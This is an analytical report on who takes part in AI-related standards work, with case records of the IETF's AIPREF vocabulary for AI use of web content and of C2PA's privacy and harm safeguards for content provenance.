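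Philippe Saint-Aubin, who represented the European Trade Union Confederation, estimated that each standard takes a participant two to ten hours a month. Developing one usually takes two to five years. A small organisation could perhaps manage that for a single standard, but JTC 21 had about 35 pieces of work under way by early 2025. Following them all would take 70 to 350 hours a month, the work of up to about two full-time people. The total is probably below 350, because the busiest stages don't all coincide.

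Attending only some meetings can be nearly useless. Chiara Giovannini of ANEC, the European consumer organisation, said that some national consumer groups had lost their good standing by missing meetings, and their national bodies had then disregarded their contributions. Mary Towers of Britain's Trades Union Congress said that missing a single meeting could leave an inexperienced representative unsure what the group was discussing. She also called the jargon a real barrier.

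The institute then held an online workshop for civil society organisations, most of which had no experience of standards work. Fewer than a quarter of those that answered could meet the rules for joining JTC 21 as a liaison organisation, which include having representatives in at least four countries. None was certain it could spare the time, and none met the condition for EU funding, which is a mandate from organisations in two thirds of member states.

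Attending doesn't guarantee influence either. Saint-Aubin found that the union confederation's comments on one 60-page standard had produced a single footnote. Giovannini described a European standard on lifts, drafted mainly by representatives of five dominant manufacturers, that set button contrast too low for visually impaired people. The Commission declined to give that standard legal effect because it failed the accessibility requirements. These are one side's recollections, and a manufacturer might remember the argument differently. But in the lift case, as in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, an outside authority stopped a text that the committee had let through or might have accepted.

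For *From trustworthy AI to technical standards*, a doctoral thesis at Télécom Paris, Gornet (2025) also interviewed JTC 21 experts. Experts from large companies tended to work in teams, because their employers could afford it. Academics and civil society experts struggled to find the time and money and were often frustrated. Kaeo heard something similar about colleagues at the IETF, which has very different rules. A team can divide up the drafts and cover for someone who is ill, but a lone expert has no one to cover a missed week.

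Gornet also found that the AI Act's emphasis on ethics and fundamental rights confused many of the technical specialists, who were under pressure to finish on time. The experts best placed to clear up that confusion probably have the least time to attend meetings. Gornet warned that one of the main standards might largely repeat existing ethical and legal requirements. A standard that repeats the law would not add any protection for people applying for jobs through an AI system.

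Smaller companies describe some of the same problems. For *European AI Standards*, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025) interviewed 23 European organisations that build AI applications, including the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The organisations had between 5 and 4,000 staff, and only a small fraction took an active part in AI standards work. Most small and medium-sized providers said they were "rarely" or "irregularly" involved, mainly because they lacked resources and knowledge. Several thought the process favoured larger corporations.

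The authors have a stake in the subject. Robert Kilian sits on the board of the German AI Association and runs a company that tests AI systems, where Dominik Ebel also works. Linda Jäck works for the policy institute of a venture capital firm. The interviewees wanted lighter rules and later deadlines, which gave them some reason to present the process as unfair to them. Still, a firm that admits it rarely takes part is probably telling the truth. The study also supports Olson's prediction that the biggest companies will be overrepresented even within industry.

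### How well the studies support each barrier

| Barrier | What people describe | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Travel, meeting fees, lack of paid staff | IETF surveys, Kaeo, Gornet, Ada Lovelace Institute, Kilian and colleagues |
| Time | Reading, years of meetings, other work | IETF surveys, Gornet, Ada Lovelace Institute, Kilian and colleagues |
| Procedure | Complex processes, eligibility rules, not knowing how to start | IETF surveys, Kaeo, Ada Lovelace Institute, Kilian and colleagues |
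| Language | Spoken and written English; jargon | IETF surveys and Kaeo on English; Ada Lovelace Institute on jargon |
| Culture | Aggressive argument, exclusion from informal talks, dismissal of non-engineers | Kaeo; IETF surveys in part |
| Secrecy | Unpublished names and an opaque process | Ada Lovelace Institute |

Lack of money and lack of time are the best-supported barriers, because people from both companies and charities report them in both bodies. The two are hard to separate, since an organisation usually has to pay someone to spend time on the work. The three studies of JTC 21 may not be fully independent, because so few civil society experts sit on the committee that Gornet and the Ada Lovelace Institute could have interviewed some of the same people.

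The evidence on procedure is nearly as broad, but the problems differ between the IETF and Europe. Anyone can join the IETF, but newcomers then have to work out how it operates. In Europe, an organisation may not meet the conditions for joining. A better newcomers' guide would therefore help at the IETF but do little for a charity that fails the European conditions because it has members in only one country.

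The best evidence on language barriers comes from the 2023 IETF survey, in which respondents in Asia and Latin America rated their listening, speaking and writing in English much lower than respondents elsewhere did. The survey was in English, so it probably understates the problem. One of Kaeo's interviewees similarly said that research conducted only in English can create its own language barrier.

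The evidence on culture comes almost entirely from the IETF, whose arguments happen in public. JTC 21 could be just as hostile or much friendlier. The evidence on secrecy comes from a single interview study, though JTC 21's confidentiality rules are documented, and the institute that conducted the study encountered them when looking for people to interview. The IETF publishes its mailing lists and drafts, so secrecy can't explain much of the skew in participation there.

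People may also give reasons that sound better than the real ones. An organisation that says "We don't have time" may have considered standards work and decided that something else matters more. Giovannini once asked a coalition of 15 groups specialising in AI policy how to reword ambiguous legal requirements, and none replied, though replying would have taken far less time than joining a committee. Some groups may therefore stay away because they have little interest, or because they reasonably judge that lobbying lawmakers gets better results, and extra funding wouldn't necessarily change that.

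### The people nobody asked

Self-reports can't show whether a missing group would have changed a standard's text, or how many people a barrier keeps out when those people never get the questionnaire. Each study reached a few outsiders, but most of them had some connection to the process.

In its 2023 survey, the IETF asked former regulars why they had stopped participating. Their main reasons, such as changes in their working lives, were mostly outside the IETF's control. About 10% said they couldn't get their ideas adopted, and a similar share said it was too hard to learn how to take part effectively. The survey went only to people still on a mailing list, so it missed anyone who had unsubscribed in frustration. The IETF also thought the group of former regulars too small to break down further. Another 76 respondents had never read or posted to a list, but the questionnaire skipped to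 the end without asking them why.

Kaeo tried to fill this gap by contacting women who had left, but the report doesn't separate their answers from everyone else's. All 31 interviewees said that the IETF had been good for their professional and personal goals, which suggests that few had left in disgust. One of them pointed out that nobody had counted the women who attended and then stopped contributing. Another suggestion was to study why women may drop out after three to five years.

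The Ada Lovelace Institute searched most widely for people outside the process, inviting anti-poverty groups among others. Most organisations without a background in technology didn't reply or said they felt uncomfortable discussing the subject. Of the 25 people who attended, fewer than half answered the polls or joined the discussion. Kilian and colleagues reached many non-participants, but all of them worked for organisations that build AI, and none represented the people whose job or loan applications it assesses.

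The IETF can at least identify everyone who attended a single meeting and never returned, because they are in its registration records. Contacting a random sample of a few hundred, and following up until most had answered, would probably reveal more about why people leave than sending another 50,000 invitations to current subscribers.

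## Case record of signals about AI use of web content at the IETF

A full set of drafts, emails and minutes can sometimes reveal more about who changed a standard than a survey can. The IETF's AI Preferences working group (AIPREF) publishes all three. According to the history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, the IETF chartered the group on 7 January 2025 to let websites state how AI systems may use their content, and expected finished specifications by the end of August 2025. In November 2026 participants were still debating what the signals should mean.

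News publishers usually want search engines to list their articles, because the links bring readers. They may not want chatbots to answer questions from the same articles, because readers then have little reason to visit the site. But if a publisher's refusal of chatbots also covered the AI tool that a blind reader uses to describe web pages, that reader would lose access.

### What a website would write

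Websites already use a file called robots.txt to tell crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, what they may fetch. AIPREF's signal concerns what a company does with a page afterwards. Keller and Thomson (2026), in *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, give the wording as it stood in September 2026. Paul Keller is policy director of Open Future, a European policy group, and Martin Thomson works at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Under their draft, a news site that wants to appear in search results but keep its articles out of chatbots could put this in robots.txt:

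```
User-Agent: *
Allow: /
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, ai-use=n, search=y
```

The site's server could also send the last line as an HTTP header, a piece of information that travels with each page.

The label `train-ai` covers using a page to adjust the learned parameters of a generative model, meaning one that produces text, images or other content. The label `ai-use` covers giving the page to such a model as input, unless the user supplied it directly. It would apply to retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a chatbot looks up articles before it answers. The label `search` covers applications that mainly direct people to pages. These applications must link to the original, and permission for search doesn't let them write summaries. That permission overrides the site's answers for the other two labels, so a search engine could still train its ranking system on this site's articles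 if it used the trained system only for search.

If a site states no preference, each answer is "unknown". Keller and Thomson take no position on how an AI company should treat an "unknown", so the company would choose the default for a site whose owner has never heard of AIPREF. If a site's robots.txt and headers disagree, the stricter answer applies.

Companies may also ignore the signal. The group's charter excludes technical enforcement, according to *AI Preferences (aipref) Internet Drafts*. The IETF's *Progress on AI Preferences* (2025) gives one reason not to follow a signal blindly: the person who posted it may have no legal right to control the content.

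### The first "AI use" category

The group built its first vocabulary on a proposal from Open Future, and then changed the list of categories several times.

| Draft | Uses that a site could allow or refuse |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, AI use, search |
| September 2025 | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| October 2025 | Automated processing, foundation model production, AI output, search |
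| August 2026 | AI model training, search |
| September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search |

In the July 2025 draft, "AI use" meant giving content to any trained model while it was running. A refusal could therefore have covered a spam filter or a translation tool as well as a chatbot. The group argued about this for much of a two-day meeting hosted by Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, at its London offices. Open Future (2025), in *IEFT AI preferences working group*, reports that supporters wanted the category because publishers expected to build new business around these uses. Opponents said it would give publishers control over things that copyright or accessibility law lets people do without permission.

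At the group's session in Madrid later that month, someone asked how the preferences would apply to accessibility. According to the IETF (2025) minutes, the answer was that this would be up to implementers and that the group had nothing on it yet.

On 8 August the co-chairs, Mark Nottingham and Suresh Krishnan, told the editors to remove "AI use" because they could see no path to consensus in the foreseeable future. Open Future thought this made sense because the category was too broad, but pointed out that a vocabulary without it would largely match what AI developers wanted. Many rightsholders cared more about AI answers than about training, where they felt the damage had already been done. Open Future expected them to respond by refusing all automated processing except search, a much blunter signal.

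### The failed last call

The chairs issued a last call on 5 September, giving participants two weeks to object before the drafts moved towards publication. In *Re: WG Last Call* (2025), Chris Needham of the BBC objected to five main things:

- "Automated processing" reached far beyond AI.
- Publishers had no way to refuse RAG, although they had asked for one at a workshop in 2024, before the group existed.
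- The search category still let search engines write AI answers as long as they included links. No publisher could realistically refuse search, so publishers would in effect have to accept those answers.
- The phrase "no preference" could suggest that a site didn't mind, when its preference was simply unknown.
- The draft listed examples of people who might ignore a signal, such as archives and teachers, and Needham wanted to leave this to policymakers.

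Smaller choices, such as wording, also caused friction. Jo Levy, writing from a law firm's address, complained that the draft now used the label "bots" for automated processing and that the list archive contained no discussion of the word. Keller (2025) replied that the two editors had chosen it in response to feedback.

Several participants responded to the last call with fundamental objections, according to the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025). The chairs had not expected this, and on 23 September the IETF moved the target date back a year, to August 2026.

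### The Zürich redesign

The group met for three days from 30 September at Google's office in Zürich, with remote access. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* (2025) gives the fullest account. Participants from companies that develop AI and run search engines had proposed defining the categories by what a user sees rather than by what goes into a model. A small team drafted a version with one category for any AI output and a narrower one for search results made up of links and verbatim excerpts.

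Representatives of a search company then confirmed that ordinary search currently depends heavily on training AI on the pages in its index. A site that allowed search but refused training might therefore have disappeared from the results. The team rewrote both output categories to include the training each one required. Participants couldn't agree on a name for the search category, so they called it "Lederhosen" for the rest of the meeting.

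This is the clearest case in the record of companies changing the structure of the text. They did it partly with a fact about search engines that outsiders could not easily have known. But the same fact supported a rule that favoured them by letting search companies keep training models on pages whose owners had refused other training. At a later meeting, participants insisted that companies use these models only for search, and the September 2026 draft includes that limit.

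In October 2025, Cloudflare's *Vocabulary For Expressing Content Signals* (Tremante and Romm, 2025) proposed three categories: search without AI summaries, AI input and AI training. Cloudflare had taken a different route, but its categories resembled the Zürich ones. Open Future took the resemblance as a sign that both sets might match what website owners wanted to control.

The new design didn't last long. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025) outlines two sessions in Montreal that November, though it carries a notice that it is AI-generated and may contain errors. The group was "back to square one". Erin Simon of Google objected that the output category also covered results passed from one program to another, which brought back the problem of regulating a system's internal workings. Others found the definition broad and confusing.

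Participants disagreed more sharply about automated processing. Lila Bailey said the category would cover screen readers, captioning and text-to-speech. Meredith Jacob added that most disabled people rely on general-purpose commercial tools, so a company that obeyed a broad refusal could unintentionally block their access. Bradley Silver of the publisher Advance replied that publishers needed a broad category because they often couldn't tell who was crawling their sites or why. The group reached no consensus, and the chairs expected to remove both automated processing and AI output from the draft.

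### Whether the signal would stay voluntary

Some participants doubted that AI companies would be able to ignore the signal, and the companies might have cared less about its wording if they could. The EU has a code of practice that helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it commit to following robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable.

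In the emails quoted in Cooper's *Re: -04 drafts for evaluation* (2025), participants disagreed about what EU law required of companies. Simon wrote that it required them to follow robots.txt and its successors. Keller answered that the code was voluntary, that 27 organisations including Google had signed it, and that it covered only the training of models. Silver backed Keller. Simon replied that the European Commission saw the code as explaining duties companies already had under the Act.

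Alissa Cooper, another participant, pointed out that one of the group's drafts formally updated the robots.txt standard, so the group had not settled whether its signal would count as a new version. The code isn't law, as Keller said, but a company that has signed it, as Google has, would find it harder to ignore a signal that counted as part of robots.txt. Such a company therefore had good reason to argue over the definitions.

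### The end-user impact draft

*AI Preferences Signaling* (Badii and colleagues, November 2025) argued that publishers and AI developers had been the dominant voices in the group, and that other internet users, including researchers, disabled people and small creators, had come up less often. The draft gives no count to support this, though the disputes up to then had mostly been between publishers and AI companies.

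The draft's more specific warnings are easier to check against the text. A refusal of all automated processing could affect spam filters, tools that detect harmful language and tools that describe pages to blind readers. A platform that sets one signal for its whole site would be choosing for millions of people who had posted there and might want something else. Small developers and researchers would find it harder than large companies to work out whether they could lawfully ignore a refusal, and might avoid the content altogether. The draft proposed that people should be able to use ordinary commercial tools for lawful purposes, regardless of a site's stated preference.

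The draft expired on 30 May 2026. IETF drafts lapse after six months unless somebody renews them, so the expiry was not a rejection. The group had never adopted the draft, but some of its concerns reached the main text. The September 2026 draft has no category for automated processing, and `ai-use` excludes material that the user supplies directly. It addresses platforms that express preferences on their users' behalf only by warning that a signal in robots.txt shows just the server's preference.

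### Training and abuse detectors

By March 2026, most of the contested terms were no longer in the draft. Nate Hake, a blogger, said the central issue was the draft's lack of a category for AI summaries, and Needham agreed (IETF, *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting*, 2026). Thomson asked for written proposals at least a week before each meeting. That month, Nottingham told the IETF's plenary meeting that the group made progress at its interim meetings but little between them (IETF minutes, 2026).

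The next interim meeting took place at Cisco's office in Toronto from 14 to 16 April. The draft's training category then covered only "foundation models", the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. Some participants feared a company could get around a refusal by saying its model wasn't a foundation model. The IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) describe two replacements, one covering models that could generate content or were designed to, and the other covering AI models in general. Supporters of the broader version warned of a "bait-and-switch", in which a company trains a model for some other purpose and later uses it to generate content. A poll of the room strongly favoured the broader version.

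The broader version could hinder safety work, because online services train classifiers to recognise spam, security threats and images of child sexual abuse, and a refusal of all AI training would cover those too. Participants had discussed this on the first day, and Silver was among those who worried about restricting harmless tools, so publishers weren't simply pushing for the widest definition they could get. A small group met over lunch and proposed an explicit exception for simple classifiers, but the wording at the end of the meeting left this out and covered any use of content to produce or refine an AI model.

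A later version limited the category to models that "can generate content". Digital Medusa's *Missing Notes on AI Training Standards and Policy* describes this as an attempt to leave out models that combat abuse, but calls the wording ambiguous and broad. It argues that the definition might also cover summaries and translations that people rely on, and that the group should return to foundation models. It also objects that the group broadened the definition to stop companies from evading it, despite having always said that enforcement was a matter for the courts.

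The word "can" was a problem. If a social network trained a model to flag harassment and write a sentence explaining each decision, a website's refusal would have covered that training because the model can generate text. Keller and Thomson's August 2026 draft changed the test to whether anyone uses the model to generate content. The September draft also exempted classification, ranking and scoring, even where the model writes a rationale. A bait-and-switch is still possible to some extent, because if the network later offered the model as a chatbot, the model would count as generative, but the training would already have happened.

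In 2025 the draft covered abuse detection in its list of people who might ignore a signal. One example was a site that screens its users' uploads. The new exemption is better for such sites because they no longer have to decide whether to defy a refusal. Libraries did less well, because the later drafts no longer list who might ignore a signal. In Toronto, Bailey had wanted to keep some examples so that cautious libraries and universities would know they could carry on with research and accessibility work, but others said that granting exceptions went beyond the group's charter.

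Participants in Toronto also compared two definitions of search, one amended by Simon and the other from Romm at Cloudflare with changes by Needham. They chose the second as their starting point, then voted 75% to 25% to drop the requirement that excerpts be "verbatim", to allow translation and text-to-speech. All of these choices were provisional until confirmed on the mailing list, and the September draft still carries a notice that it does not reflect consensus.

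### The return of "AI use"

The August 2026 draft covered only training and search. The group met again on 26 August, and the September draft brought back "AI use", 13 months after the chairs had removed it. "AI use" now covers only generative models.

The September draft also at least partly met all five of the BBC's last-call requests. It dropped automated processing, gave publishers a category that covers RAG, tightened the search category, replaced "no preference" with "unknown", and removed the list of exceptions. Needham's emails may not have been the only cause, because other participants wanted several of the same changes, some for opposite reasons. User advocates, for example, had opposed automated processing because it gave publishers too much control.

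The main dispute that autumn was over the words "directly provided by the user". When a user pastes a link into a chatbot and asks for a summary, they choose the page but the company's software fetches it. If a link counts as directly provided, the category could become much less useful to publishers. If it doesn't, a site could refuse to let readers use an AI tool on a page they can read themselves. Keller and Thomson left the question open in the September draft.

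The group met online on 21 October. On 6 November, co-chair Nottingham circulated a draft agenda for IETF 127 in San Francisco and asked participants about a possible further meeting in February 2027, so Nottingham evidently didn't expect the group to finish its work in San Francisco.

### A small tally of the mailing list

The IETF's public archive of the AIPREF mailing list held 1,589 messages in early November 2026. Of the latest 40, sent between 26 August and 6 November, 4 were automated notices and 17 people wrote the other 36.

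| Sender | Messages |
|---|---|
| Mark Nottingham, co-chair | 12 |
| Nate Hake, blogger | 4 |
| Martin Thomson, Mozilla | 3 |
| Three other people | 2 each |
| Eleven other people | 1 each |

Nottingham sent 12 messages, a third of the total, and the Gini coefficient is 0.43. But judging by their subject lines, eight of the 12 dealt with administrative matters such as agendas, minutes and reminders. Without Nottingham, the coefficient falls to 0.26.

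The tally also leaves out people who shaped the text. Keller, Simon and Needham sent none of the 40 messages, although Keller co-edits the vocabulary and Simon and Needham had worked on the competing definitions of search. They did much of that work in meetings and on the site where the group edits its drafts.

Participation looked different in the November 2025 thread that included the argument about EU law. It had 47 messages from 16 people, and Nottingham wrote only two of them. Farzaneh Badiei, whose surname appears as Badii on the end-user draft, wrote five and Google's Simon wrote two, but that doesn't show that Badiei had more influence than Google. A single message from Hake on 31 August started a seven-message discussion of what "directly provided" means, the question that the September draft leaves open. But participants had raised a similar point in Toronto, so the archive doesn't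 show who put the question on the agenda.

### Why it has taken so long

AIPREF missed its original target date and then the revised one. Some of the delay was due to a bad forecast, since the chairs had called the first schedule very ambitious.

Real disagreement explains most of the rest. Publishers want a say over AI answers that may replace visits to their sites. AI companies don't want to give publishers control over every use of a model, and user advocates don't want websites to decide which tools their readers may use. The participants also didn't agree on what they were regulating. After Zürich, the lessons in the editors' slides for the IETF included that "search isn't an agreed concept" and that search uses a lot of AI, including training.

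Skewed participation is a weaker explanation for the delay. Publishers took part throughout, and the BBC helped to stop a draft that lacked the category it wanted. User advocates and AI companies had both opposed the first version of that category. A more representative group would have included more user advocates and might well have taken longer. Skewed participation could still have affected which problems got attention, as Badii and colleagues claimed. The record contains no sign that ordinary readers, whom the result would affect, took part in any number.

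Because the IETF requires rough consensus, the disagreement caused a delay. A majority vote at the Toronto meeting in April 2026 could have settled the definition of training, but a website's refusal would then have covered the training of spam filters and child abuse detectors. Writing the text exempting these uses took another five months. Outvoting the search companies might not have achieved much, because they could have ignored the signal.

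## Case record of privacy and harm safeguards in content provenance

C2PA publishes each version of its standard but keeps the discussions between versions largely confidential, so outsiders can rarely tell who requested an edit, as they sometimes can with AIPREF. The best evidence comes from comparing the versions and from the human rights group WITNESS, which joined at the start in 2021 and has written about its work there.

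### How a camera makes and signs a record

Suppose a bystander photographs a police officer beating a protester, using a phone that supports the standard. C2PA set out the main steps in its first specification, and they have stayed much the same since:

1. The camera app writes a set of statements, called assertions. They can cover the camera, the time, the place and any edits.
2. The app computes a hash of the picture, a short string that changes if anyone alters the picture, and adds it to the statements.
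3. It lists the statements in a "claim", with a hash of each, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It packs the statements, claim and signature into a "manifest" and embeds this in the picture file.
5. If someone edits the picture in another program that supports the standard, that program adds its own manifest and keeps the earlier one.

A newspaper's software can then check the record. If H is the hash function and *h* is the hash in the record, the software tests whether

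H(picture received) = *h*  and  Verify(public key, claim, signature) = true

The first test fails if someone changed the picture after the app signed the record, and the second fails if someone changed the claim. The software also checks whether a trusted authority certifies the key.

Passing these tests doesn't make the statements true. As *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) explains, a valid signature shows which key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. If the phone's clock was wrong, the record will have a valid signature but the wrong time.

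Image generators can sign records too, so the standard can be used to disclose that media is AI-made. According to the version history in C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the edit history gained a field for the type of source in October 2022. *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), the fullest independent study, lists "Pure algorithmic media" as one possible description. The disclosure works only if the generator adds it and everyone who later handles the file keeps it. Michael Lampe of OpenAI told Kaye and Dixon that the main obstacle was the common practice of stripping such data from files when people upload or share them.

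For the bystander, the record may instead disclose too much. C2PA's January 2026 specification gives an example of a photograph's record that includes the GPS location. A time and location could lead the police to the window from which the bystander took the picture. Ingo Boltz, who tested the technology on an election observation mission, warned of "the threat of persecution through metadata" that identifies a phone and its owner.

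C2PA supports invisible watermarks and fingerprints that let software find a stored copy of a provenance record after a platform has stripped the original. But C2PA acknowledges in its harm assessment that the same search could turn up an earlier copy and expose information the creator has since deleted.

### What WITNESS asked for

WITNESS helps people use video to document abuses. Before C2PA existed, WITNESS ran deepfake workshops in Malaysia, Brazil and South Africa and contributed to a white paper by the Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-funded forerunner of C2PA. It therefore came to C2PA with expertise that few charities have.

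*WITNESS and the C2PA Harms and Misuse Assessment Process* (Gregory, 2021) records what WITNESS asked for before the first C2PA specification came out. WITNESS wanted people to be free not to use the provenance system and to control their own privacy. It didn't want the system to depend on identity. It also wanted to resist any legal or practical requirement to use provenance records in order to be trusted or visible online.

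*Embedding Human Rights in Technical Standards* (Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory, 2025) describes how WITNESS helped write C2PA's guiding principles, which require reviews of the specifications for misuse, threats to human rights and disproportionate risks to vulnerable groups. When a proposed feature later raised a human rights problem, WITNESS could point to a commitment everyone had accepted and didn't have to argue about values again.

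WITNESS also pressed for a Threats and Harms Task Force, which it now co-chairs. The task force looks for security weaknesses in the specification and ways people could misuse it. WITNESS leads the work on misuse.

This is a participant's account, but other documents support parts of it. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Exploring the Open Standard for Content Provenance* reports on a 2021 panel where Sam Gregory of WITNESS and Leonard Rosenthol of Adobe both discussed the principles and the task force's work. Rosenthol chairs C2PA's technical working group, so the work had at least public support from a senior company engineer. C2PA also says it relied partly on WITNESS's global consultations to judge how severe and likely each harm was.

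Gregory wrote that members other than WITNESS had championed many of the safeguards, which makes it harder to say what would have happened if WITNESS had stayed away.

### The assessment of 38 harms

The assessment lists 38 potential harms in four categories: denial of consequential services, infringement of human rights, erosion of social and democratic structures, and physical or psychological harm. The task force adapted its method from a Microsoft framework for modelling harms and a human rights review by the consultancy BSR. It considered how both the intended use and the abuse of the standard might harm people, including those who never use it.

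C2PA (2024) sorts its responses to possible harms into changes to the specification, guidance for implementers, and action outside the standard. One such harm is that a government might track dissidents through online stores of provenance records. The specification doesn't require anyone to store records online or make them searchable, and the guidance recommends letting creators choose whether to take part. Outside the standard, C2PA should promote ways to make products comply with its principles.

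The first of these responses wouldn't help a dissident whose app uploads every record automatically, because the specification doesn't forbid uploading, even though it doesn't require it. C2PA repeatedly gives another response to harms such as doxxing, police surveillance and loss of anonymity: since version 2.0, the assertions it controls cannot include explicit personally identifiable information. That should keep out names, but a time and a place can sometimes identify a person just as well.

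WITNESS and the task force collected outside feedback before version 1.0 of the standard, and WITNESS later ran consultations in Nairobi, Bogotá, São Paulo and Bangkok. The last two meetings probably took place after version 2.0 came out in January 2024, judging by WITNESS's write-ups, which date from May 2023 to October 2024. If so, those meetings couldn't have influenced version 2.0, which made the biggest change to the standard's treatment of identity.

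The task force meant the assessment to be continuous, but C2PA still published the June 2024 list of responses with version 2.4 of the specification. One entry lists W3C credentials, which let people prove facts about themselves, as one of the standard's privacy features, although C2PA had removed them five months before the list's date.

Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory say it is uncertain how much such assessments influence technical outcomes. In June 2025 they thought it too early to tell whether C2PA would prioritize the recommended protections over commercial pressure and implementers' preferences.

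### Identity, control and redaction by version

| Safeguard | 1.0 (December 2021) | 2.0 (January 2024) | 2.2 (May 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creator's identity | Optional; the signer may be anonymous | Outside the core standard | Outside the core standard, in an optional add-on |
| Creator's control over the record | Creators "always have control" | Creators "always have control" | Implementers "strongly encouraged" to offer control over "certain" data |
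| Deleting the edit history | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Who can sign as trusted | No C2PA list required | Hardware and software with a certificate that traces to C2PA's trust list | Hardware and software with a certificate that traces to C2PA's trust list |

Version 1.0 of the C2PA specification made identity optional, as WITNESS had asked before the release. The signer could be pseudonymous, anonymous, or a device such as a camera. People could also attach credentials that named them, and C2PA kept this option in its April 2023 version. Letting a device sign is also convenient for camera makers, and the published record doesn't show whether identity was made optional for that reason or because of WITNESS's request.

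C2PA went much further in version 2.0, removing people and organisations from its account of who acts in the system, along with personal credentials and "identified humans". This also closed a privacy gap in the edit history, which had contained a field for actors. Software may not delete the edit history, so a name in that field would probably have been permanent.

Andy Parsons of Adobe told Kaye and Dixon that the purpose of the deletion was to separate how someone made a file from who made it. Other deletions in version 2.0 support this explanation. For example, C2PA removed the assertion creators used to state whether companies could train AI on their work, and that assertion has little to do with anonymity.

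Kaye and Dixon mention C2PA's aim of protecting marginalised and at-risk creators, which is close to the principles that WITNESS helped to write, so WITNESS may have had an indirect influence. But WITNESS appears in neither Parsons's explanation nor C2PA's version history, so this change is weak evidence that civil society altered the standard.

A separate group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, soon brought identity back as an optional add-on. The group, whose chair also works for Adobe, first met in February 2024 and approved *Identity Assertion* (2024) that September. *Identity Assertion* lets people tie a file to an identity they can prove is theirs, for example through a social media account or a government document. Photographers who want credit for their work need something like it, and WITNESS had asked for identity to be optional rather than excluded.

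In its harm assessment, C2PA warned that governments could use official digital certificates to suppress speech or persecute journalists. That risk of coercion remains, but a separate group now writes the rules for attaching an identity, so C2PA's task force can no longer reduce the risk just by changing the core specification.

C2PA's wording on creators' control became weaker. In versions 1.0 and 2.0, C2PA said that creators and publishers always controlled whether to include a record and what went into it. By version 2.2, it only "strongly encouraged" implementers to let them control "certain" data, and the January 2026 version has the same wording. Neither sentence was binding, since both appear in the introduction to illustrate the guiding principles. The newer one may simply describe more accurately what a camera maker has to do. Still, the change is hard to count as a gain for WITNESS,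 which wanted users to have control.

The rules on redaction (deleting statements from a record) changed much less. When a program uses the bystander's photograph in a new file, it may delete some statements, such as the location, but it must record the deletion. Viewers can usually tell what type of information is missing. The program must not delete the edit history, which C2PA considers essential to understanding the file.

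The ban on deleting the edit history from a picture's record disadvantages creators who don't want to reveal how they edited it. But the edit history also contains the field that identifies AI-made media, so without the ban, a program could delete the AI label and pass on the rest of the record as if it were complete. Someone who wants to deceive viewers can still remove the whole record, but viewers then have no signed history to rely on.

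### Binding rules and guidance

Most of C2PA's protections for the bystander are only recommendations. It recommends that apps ask for consent before they collect data, let creators delete stored records, and have a person check the matches that a watermark or fingerprint produces. Its binding rules prohibit deleting the edit history, require redactions to be recorded, and prohibit replacing the exact hash with a watermark or fingerprint.

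Castellanos Rivadeneira and Gregory connect the guidance on controlling personal information directly to privacy concerns in the harm assessment. They say WITNESS was heavily involved in early versions of C2PA's explainer for the general public. The best-documented influence on C2PA's published texts is therefore in documents that implementers are free to ignore. WITNESS warns that companies could cite such documents as proof that they have dealt with human rights concerns, even if they haven't changed their products.

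Guidance can still matter, because a designer who has never thought about informers or secret police may follow a ready-made consent screen to save work. But Kaye and Dixon quote the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which noted that nobody can enforce C2PA's recommendations and that a malicious or negligent toolmaker could expose users' information without consent.

### The list of trusted signers

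Anyone can write a program that signs records, so software that checks them needs to know which signatures to trust. C2PA keeps a trust list of certificate authorities, organisations that issue certificates to approved cameras and software. It set up the list in version 2.0, but C2PA (2025) says it remained internal and unofficial until the recent conformance programme. Kaye and Dixon complained that C2PA had published very little about the tests or who managed the list, though they hadn't reviewed the new programme.

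The C2PA conformance programme had a soft launch in June 2025, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust*. Companies seeking approval sign a legal agreement, supply diagrams and other documents, and answer questions from the programme's staff, according to the Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. C2PA says an "Administering Authority" vets their products against technical and security requirements.

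Anyone can now search the lists of approved products and certificate authorities, which partly addresses the complaint about secrecy. C2PA planned to freeze the interim list on 1 January 2026, leaving existing certificates usable until they expire. New authorities have since joined the official list, including Irdeto, a video security company that announced its approval in April (Irdeto, 2026).

The list makes it harder to pass off a fake record as a trusted one, but it also limits how small media organisations can vouch for their own footage. Before version 2.0, they could sign their own work without being on any list. C2PA acknowledges that the new rule may make signing harder for smaller organisations and individuals. A community newsroom can still use somebody else's approved app, but the app's maker then decides what the record contains. C2PA introduced this rule in the same version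 that removed names from the core record.

### Critics and C2PA's replies

Boltz also objected that viewers would distrust honest pictures if software marked their origin as "unknown" because the signer wasn't on a list. C2PA replies that a missing record doesn't make a picture untrustworthy, and that some creators have good reasons not to use the system. Rosenthol told Kaye and Dixon that the standard assesses the signer, not the truth of the content, and that a record can be "well-formed" or "valid" without being fully "trusted". These distinctions are sensible, but C2PA can't make every platform display them or every viewer understand them.

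Other critics doubt that the system is secure enough. *Authenticated Contradictions* cites analyses which found that an attacker could replace a record with an altered one, or craft a file that picks up someone else's legitimate history. C2PA says that version 2.1, released in September 2024, dealt with all publicly disclosed security vulnerabilities. But *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* concluded in April 2026 that people should not yet rely on the standard for journalism or legal evidence, which are two of the main reasons someone filming an abuse would accept the privacy risk.

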